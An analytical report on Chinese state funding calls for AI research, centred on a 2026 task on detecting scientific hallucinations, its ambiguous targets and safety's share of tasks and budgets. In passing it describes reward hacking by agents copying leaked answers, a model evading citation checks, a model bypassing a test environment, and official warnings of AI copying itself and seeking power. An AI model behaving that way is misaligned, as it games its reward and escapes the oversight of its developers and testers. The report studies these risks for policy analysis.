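The title of Task 4.1 includes "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), which means making a model's reasoning agree with scientific mechanisms, such as the laws of chemistry or the way a disease develops. This differs from the usual meaning of alignment in AI safety research, which is making a system's behaviour match intended goals and values.

A model that gives a workable recipe for a nerve agent is aligned with scientific fact but not with human values. The reverse is true of a model that refuses to give the recipe but recommends a useless drug to a patient.

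The tools could make a harmful model more dangerous. They must raise the share of a model's outputs that people could carry out, and a tool that repairs unworkable plans could also repair a plan for a weapon. The office did not mention harmful uses of science in this task. It required the teams to handle at least ten new kinds of safety risk (新型安全风险), which could include misuse, but did not name them.

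王 and 张 (2026), writing about scientific hallucination in *AI for Science中的机器幻觉*, use "alignment" differently. They want to reduce hallucination to align AI for science with human values. They worry that hallucination will distort conclusions, weaken rigour and entrench a neglect of theory. They propose checks on logical consistency, ethical rules and international governance, but only the checks resemble Task 4.1.

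*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, by Thais, Trotta and colleagues, argues that AI should be aligned with the goals and values of science itself, and that general alignment research does not adequately address this. The paper describes research narrowing towards problems that suit AI, and developers pursuing benchmarks that have little to do with what scientists need. Task 4.1 would not detect either problem. A model's output could cite only real papers and be consistent with the laws of physics even while researchers abandoned important questions because the model could not help with them.

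### The targets

The office set more specific targets for Task 4.1 than MOST had set in 2022, when it required a 20% rise in undefined "trustworthiness":

| What the team must measure | Target |
|---|---|
| False citations | At least 90% detection rate and 90% detection accuracy |
| Sources of data | At least 85% accuracy in tracing |
| Whether knowledge is out of date | At least 80% accuracy |
| Known hallucinations, breaches of scientific laws and unworkable outputs | At least 90% accuracy in automatic detection and repair |
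| At least ten new kinds of safety risk | The same 90% |
| Average hallucination rate in the main uses, after repair | Down at least 15% |
| Share of outputs that people could carry out, after repair | Up at least 15% |

The teams must also build benchmarks for at least ten fields and put the tools to use in three. The tools have to work reliably for writing papers and solving scientific problems.

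No target specifically covers poisoned tools or errors that spread between agents, so a team could include them among the ten new kinds of risk or choose ten easier ones instead.

### When most alarms are wrong

Like the attack detectors in the cyberspace programme, a tool that judges 90% of citations correctly can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a set of AI-written papers contains 1,000 citations, of which 50 (5%) are false, and the tool is right about 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. It flags 45 of the false citations, but it also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Only about a third of its alarms are correct:

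P(false | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

Such a tool is still useful to a person who checks the citations it flags. That person checks 140 citations instead of 1,000, and only five of the 860 that the tool passes are false. Automatic repair is riskier, because a tool that replaced every citation it flagged would replace 95 correct ones.

Whether this tool would meet the target depends on what the office means by "detection accuracy" (检测准确率). The tool would pass if the term means the share of all citations judged correctly, which is exactly 90%. If it means the share of alarms that are correct, the tool would fail, because it raises 95 false alarms and could raise only five to pass.

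The result depends just as much on the share of false citations in the test. With 500 true and 500 false citations, the same tool would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. A team could therefore meet the target under either definition by putting enough false citations in its benchmark, even if most of the tool's alarms in real use would be false.

### What a 15% fall means

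The hallucination target can also be read in two ways. If 20% of a model's statements are wrong, a relative fall of 15% would bring the rate down to 17%, a change a scientist might hardly notice, while a fall of 15 percentage points would bring it down to 5%. The office more likely meant a relative fall, since a model with a 10% error rate cannot improve by 15 points.

A relative fall of 15% looks small beside the target of 90% accuracy in detection and repair. If the tools repaired 90% of all hallucinations, the rate would fall from 20% to 2%. The 90% may apply only to kinds of error that the teams have already identified. If those made up a sixth of the model's errors, repairing 90% of them would reduce the total by 15%. In that case, the office may have expected the tools to miss most errors in real use.

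Teams could also meet these targets by making the model produce less. Suppose a model proposes 100 experiments, of which 60 are workable. If a tool deletes 14 of the other 40, the workable share rises from 60% to about 70%, a relative rise of more than 15%, even though the model has proposed no new workable experiments. The office tried to prevent this by requiring that the model's general abilities not decline, but it did not specify a test for them.

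### Three teams in a race

The office plans to fund three teams to do the same work for Task 4.1 at the same time and compete, which it calls a horse race (赛马制). No other task in the call works this way. The call does not include the rules of the race, but under its June notice the office assesses all projects at key points and uses the results to decide on further support. A team that falls behind could therefore lose support before its two years are over.

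The teams can try different methods, such as using databases, a second model that criticises the first, or simulated experiments. The office needs a common test to compare them fairly, but it has asked every team to build its own benchmarks, and a tool is likely to do well on a benchmark that its own makers designed.

The office could avoid this problem by running all three tools on all three sets of benchmarks, but it would still need many test cases. Suppose one tool detects 91% of false citations in the long run and another detects 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The worse tool would score higher about a third of the time on a test with 200 false citations, and about 4% of the time on a test with 5,000.

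Each team, like those in the other five tasks, must also raise at least four yuan for every yuan of central money, so the central government would pay no more than a fifth of the cost. The office did not publish the size of the grants. Companies that contribute must provide three years of audited accounts as well as the usual written commitment, and they cannot use money from local government projects.

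The most likely backers are companies that sell AI models to laboratories, because their customers want fewer errors. But a company that pays four-fifths of the cost of a checking tool has an interest in how well its own model scores. It also takes a bigger risk than in an ordinary project, because its team may lose to a competing team. The office encourages open-source results, so the company's rivals may also be able to use the tool for free.

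The office announced the call in mid-June and stopped accepting applications on 17 July, so applicants had only about a month. Researchers at NYU Shanghai had less than three weeks, because the university wanted their materials by 5 July to review them first.

No list of winners has been found. Recommending bodies had until 24 July to confirm the proposals, and reviews followed, so the Task 4.1 projects are unlikely to finish before the second half of 2028.

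### Later calls and the five-year plan

The programme issued at least two more calls in 2026. An August list of funding opportunities from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's institute in Shenzhen includes a call for AI projects to be chosen by "competition in place of review" (以赛代评), with a deadline of 4 September. The order of the links suggests the call came out on 31 July.

The name implies that teams win funding through their results in a contest rather than with a written plan. This could suit safety research, because reviewers can learn more from attacking a model than from reading about its defences. But the list gives only the title and the deadline, so it is unclear whether any of the contests concerned safety. The list also gives 1 September as the deadline for the third call of the separate major project on cyberspace security, which includes the tasks on protecting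 large models.

On 27 November the office announced the first batch of projects for 2027, with applications open from 4 to 27 December 2026. The tasks are again behind a login. The office kept most of the June terms but changed the rules on who can apply. Projects that end by 30 December 2026 no longer count against applicants, whereas the earlier cut-off was 31 May. The ban on leaving an unfinished project to apply for a new one now covers core team members as well as leaders. This protects current projects from losing their specialists, but it makes new teams harder to assemble in a field as small as AI safety.

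China's new five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030, but the office did not cite it in the June call or in either notice. By contrast, the National Health Commission named the five-year plan for health in the opening sentence of its 31 July call for research on cancer and other chronic diseases.

The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025, which listed hallucination among the dangers of AI, are a closer match for Task 4.1. The opinions cover AI throughout the economy, but the office limited Task 4.1 to scientific research, so the task would not cover a bank's chatbot that invents a mortgage rule, for example.

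## How much of the programme is about safety, and how observers read it

The AI major project and its successor, the national AI programme, have issued five calls whose task lists are public. Of the 81 tasks in these calls, four are mainly about AI safety. Each call since 2020 has had one.

A task counts here if its main subject is the safety, security or trustworthiness of AI itself, which excludes tasks that use AI to make something else secure. For example, Task 2.6 of 2020 is excluded even though its title includes "risk perception". MOST (科技部) wanted software that reads 100,000 public sources in at least 20 languages and warns of risks in society, and those risks come from people rather than from the software.

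| Call | Tasks | Central money, million yuan | Tasks mainly on AI safety | Matching funds for those tasks | Tasks under a looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 | 0 | – | 3 |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 | 1 (verification) | 2:1 | 10 |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 | 1 (privacy and security) | 2:1 | 5 |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 | 1 (legislation) | None | 4 |
| 2026, first open call | 6 | Not published | 1 (scientific hallucinations) | 4:1 | 1 |

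Three of the 75 tasks in the calls up to 2022, or 4%, qualify under the rule. Among the rest, the 2020 task on shared driving came closest, and including it would raise the count to four, or 5%. Its title includes "safe and trustworthy", but most of the work is on building a car that cooperates with its driver. The 2022 task on foundation models was easier to exclude, because trustworthiness comes up in only one of its seven research subjects.

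A stricter count, limited to technical work on how models behave, might include only the verification task. The 2021 task mostly protects the people whose records train a model, and the 2022 task is legal research.

The share is somewhat higher in the special programme on cyberspace security governance. Its 2022, 2023 and 2024 calls had 53 tasks, of which four were mainly about the security of AI. Two more, on homomorphic encryption and recommendation algorithms, were partly about it, bringing the total to six, or 11%.

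### A looser rule

The looser rule in the last column also counts a task if MOST asked anywhere in it for something robust or explainable. This raises the total up to 2022 from three tasks to 22, or 29%. Including every task that mentions safety, trust, privacy or loss of control raises it to 33, or 44%.

Some of the additional work is valuable. In Task 1.1 of 2020, on brain-inspired networks, researchers had to improve performance in noisy conditions by an order of magnitude. MOST presumably meant a tenfold cut in errors, since an accuracy of 80% can't increase tenfold. Despite this ambiguity, the target is more definite than any robustness target in the verification task.

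Other tasks count as safety-related only because they use the word "explainable" or "robust". In Task 1.2 of 2020, "explainable" means that a network's workings make sense in biological terms. In Task 1.2 of 2022, MOST (科技部) wanted an explainable model of how pupils think and feel. In Task 2.5 of 2021, "robust" describes the computing platform on which AI agents train.

A 2020 task on tumour scans is harder to classify. It called for a model that could explain its diagnoses and whose help doctors would accept more than 90% of the time. Explanations can help a doctor catch a mistake, but a persuasive one may also lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

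The looser rule counts a task in full even if only a single phrase in it concerns robustness or explainability. A fairer estimate would count only that part of each of the 19 additional tasks. If that part is a tenth of the work, the total is equivalent to about five of the 75 tasks, or 6.5%; if it is a third, the total is about nine, or 12%. The true figure is unknown because MOST did not break down the work within each task.

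### From tasks to money

The share of tasks does not measure the share of money. MOST published a budget for only one of the 75 tasks, the 2022 competition for young scientists, which could spend up to 40 million yuan. That was 8.5% of the money in the call, while the competition was one of 16 tasks, or 6.3% of the call's tasks.

If every task had received an equal share of its call's budget, the three safety tasks would have received about 80 million yuan of the 2,436 million in the four calls, or 3.3%. This is less than 4% because the 2018 call had the most money and no safety task. If safety tasks received twice the average, their share would be 6.6%, and if they received half, 1.6%.

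If MOST had funded the maximum number of projects in the four calls, six of the 202 (3%) would have been in the three safety tasks. Safety's share of tasks and its share of projects differ much more in 2026, when Task 4.1 is one of six tasks (17%) but accounts for only three of up to 43 projects (7%).

MOST may also have left some of these tasks unfunded after calling for proposals, and funded others that never appeared in a public call.

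Matching-fund requirements complicate the comparison further. In the 2018 call, MOST required a 1:1 ratio of outside money to grant money for key technologies and 2:1 for sensors and chips. In 2020 it reversed these ratios, so a verification team had to raise twice as much outside money as a team designing a brain-like chip with the same grant. The 2026 ratio is higher, at 4:1, but the programme's office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) applied it to all six tasks and did not single out safety.

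Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studies how to make the internal decisions of AI models understandable to people. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Fu estimated spending less than 30% of working time on safety, partly because of a lack of funding, especially from industry. If a state grant requires a high ratio of outside matching money, a researcher in that position cannot use it to replace industry funding.

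### The case for growing support

Some observers see a real and growing commitment to AI safety in China. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that China had made "substantial progress" on the risks of more powerful AI. He credited laboratories and researchers, especially at Peking and Tsinghua universities, as well as government policy.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models) in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key research groups.

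In October 2025 China added an article to its Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to support AI research and improve risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have begun building a benchmark for AI models that covers data leaks and hallucinations.

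*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI.

The calls support part of this case. MOST's 2018 call had no safety task, but each of its next three known calls included one, as did the 2026 call from the programme's office. The office also set clearer performance targets for Task 4.1 than MOST did for verification in 2020.

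The evidence for growth is weaker than it looks, because each call since 2020 has included only one safety task. Safety's share of tasks rose from 0% in 2018 to 4.5% in 2020, 4.8% in 2021, 6.3% in 2022 and 17% in 2026, but the increase after 2020 came only from the calls listing fewer tasks. The calls' budgets also fell, from 870 million yuan in 2018 to 472 million in 2022.

According to Sixth Tone, Concordia found in its report on the period that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, whether through National Natural Science Foundation grants or through government plans and pilots. By then MOST had already published the verification, privacy and legislation tasks. Concordia's judgement could still be right, because 80 million yuan over three calls is modest for a national programme, and none of those tasks was about the more advanced AI that most concerns Concordia.

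### Proposals for a fixed share

Several prominent Chinese researchers and executives have asked for a minimum level of spending on safety. Sixth Tone reports three such proposals from late 2023:

- Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, called for 10% of capital.
- Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, called for at least a fifth of researchers.
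- Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute on international AI governance, signed a global appeal for a third of AI research and development funding.

These proposals cover AI in general, not only state programmes, but applying them to MOST's four calls shows their scale. Ten per cent of the calls' funding would have been 244 million yuan, three times the estimated amount for the safety tasks, and a third would have been 812 million, ten times that amount.

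Under the loosest rule for what counts as safety work, 44% of the tasks already qualify. If the government adopted a quota of a third without defining safety, MOST could meet it by relabelling existing tasks.

Lee's version would be easier to check inside a company, which can count its staff. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. A company with ten such people would meet Lee's standard only if it had at most 50 researchers in all. CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, write that project leaders prefer to have senior researchers improve capabilities and that companies consider delays too costly.

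### Reliability and industry before control

Other evidence suggests that the state mainly wants AI that works reliably, resists attackers and is useful to industry. Sixth Tone describes Chinese safety research as focused mostly on existing models and much less on the more advanced ones that may follow, but adds that research in the United States and Europe has a similar focus.

The guide to a 2025 National Natural Science Foundation basic research programme, translated by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, supports the view that a robust model is simply a better product. It lists poor robustness and poor explainability among the basic scientific problems of deep learning. One of the programme's stated purposes is to support a dominant position for China in international competition over science and technology.

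The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a similar emphasis in wider AI policy. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders gained confidence and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster in critical infrastructure. They also promised better AI laws, so their plans still included safety.

The tasks fit this reading well. The verification, privacy and hallucination tasks required teams to produce tools, methods or platforms for practical use. The privacy work had to function on a million devices, and the hallucination tools must help scientists write papers. Both are useful, but neither requires researchers to consider what a highly capable model might do if it pursued a goal its users did not intend.

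In the calls up to 2022, control over AI appears mainly in passing. MOST (科技部) mentioned loss of control once in 2018 and included controllability among the subjects of the 2022 legal research. But it often sought to make AI more autonomous. In Task 2.5 of 2021, MOST wanted a system that could train at least 1,000 agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The research content includes "self-maintenance and safe interaction" (自我维持与安全交互). The targets require the system to run at least 10% more efficiently than mainstream software, but include no test of safe interaction.

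Reinforcement learning can go wrong without any attacker. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. If it can read a file containing the answers, it can earn the full reward by copying them. This is called reward hacking, and more training may only make the agent better at it. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the training environments released with one Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6, leaked information through their records of past changes. None of the tasks in the five calls mentions this problem.

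The gap between policy and research is widest in 2026. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the official warnings. A framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. An expanded version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control as a principle. In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

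A month later the programme's office opened Task 1.1 of its 2026 call, for up to 18 projects on scientific agents that can generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. The research content includes "operating constraints" (运行约束) and safe operation, but the targets cover only success rates, efficiency, users, scientific breakthroughs and deployment. A team could meet all of these targets without showing that a person can stop its agent during an experiment.

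The office did not mention dangerous chemistry either, although chemistry and drug discovery are among the nine areas for these agents. A central government white paper had already warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. AI Safety in China describes the white paper as apparently the first policy document released directly by the central government to give this warning.

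Some of these omissions have reasonable explanations. MOST published its 2018 to 2022 calls before ChatGPT and well before the first framework, so they are not evidence of how it responded to either. The 2026 call covers only AI for science, and another call might deal with control. Still, agents that plan experiments would have been a natural place to start work on control.

Ding also argues that work on security can be a building block for managing more advanced AI. Some of the tasks support this. For example, a tool from Task 4.1 that checks whether a cited paper exists will work whether the model invented the title by mistake or on purpose. It is less certain to catch a model that evades the check by citing a real but irrelevant paper. The office wants the tools to compare claims with their evidence, which would help, but it did not ask the teams to test the tools against a deliberately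 deceptive model.

Better control is already a practical need. According to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had announced findings from its own monitoring of frontier models, with a headline that misuse safeguards were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

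### Red-teaming and values at the Natural Science Foundation

The National Natural Science Foundation came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers in a late 2024 call on data science and the frontiers of AI. Three of its 12 topics come under "AI governance and safety". One covers the risks of agents that perceive, plan and work together. Another covers weaknesses inside models, including ways to detect and correct abnormal behaviour. The third covers red-teaming (红队测试), in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and alignment with values and ethics (价值伦理对齐). A quarter of the topics are about safety, compared with 4% of MOST's tasks up to 2022. The call has much less money, with 35 million yuan in direct funding across all 12 topics for 10 to 15 two-year projects of about 2 to 3 million yuan each. An even split would give the three safety topics 8.75 million yuan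 together, less than a third of the average for a single task in MOST's 2022 call. Applicants could choose their topic, so the number of safety projects might be higher or lower than an even split suggests. The call has no matching requirement, so a small university group could study red-teaming without a company's backing.

### What public calls can settle

On a more cautious reading, public calls cannot establish how much China spends on AI safety. EconoTimes similarly writes that, in the wider field, paper counts measure published research but not funding, and data on charitable giving do not separate AI safety from other science. It quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". His complaint is about people outside established institutions, so there could still be substantial state funding inside them.

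Calls also exclude money that institutions receive without competing for it. Of the 28 key groups Concordia counted, 20 are at universities, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about a tenth of the papers. A university can pay a professor's salary, and a state laboratory can give its staff computing time, without either appearing in a call. The task counts could therefore understate state support considerably.

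They could also overstate it, because a project on trustworthy AI may spend most of its grant on ordinary engineering, and the winner of a safety task may have proposed only modest safety work.

The full task lists for the 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022 calls are available, and they show that MOST opened few tasks specifically on safety and none mainly about loss of control. The later calls that are unavailable would have to differ sharply from the available ones to change the overall share much. For example, if the 2025 call had 20 tasks and none was about safety, the total would be four out of 101, or 4%. At least seven of the 20 would have to be mainly about safety to bring the total above 10%.

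The funding estimates are much less robust. A single 100-million-yuan safety project assigned directly to a national laboratory would exceed the estimated central funding for all three safety tasks from 2020 to 2022.
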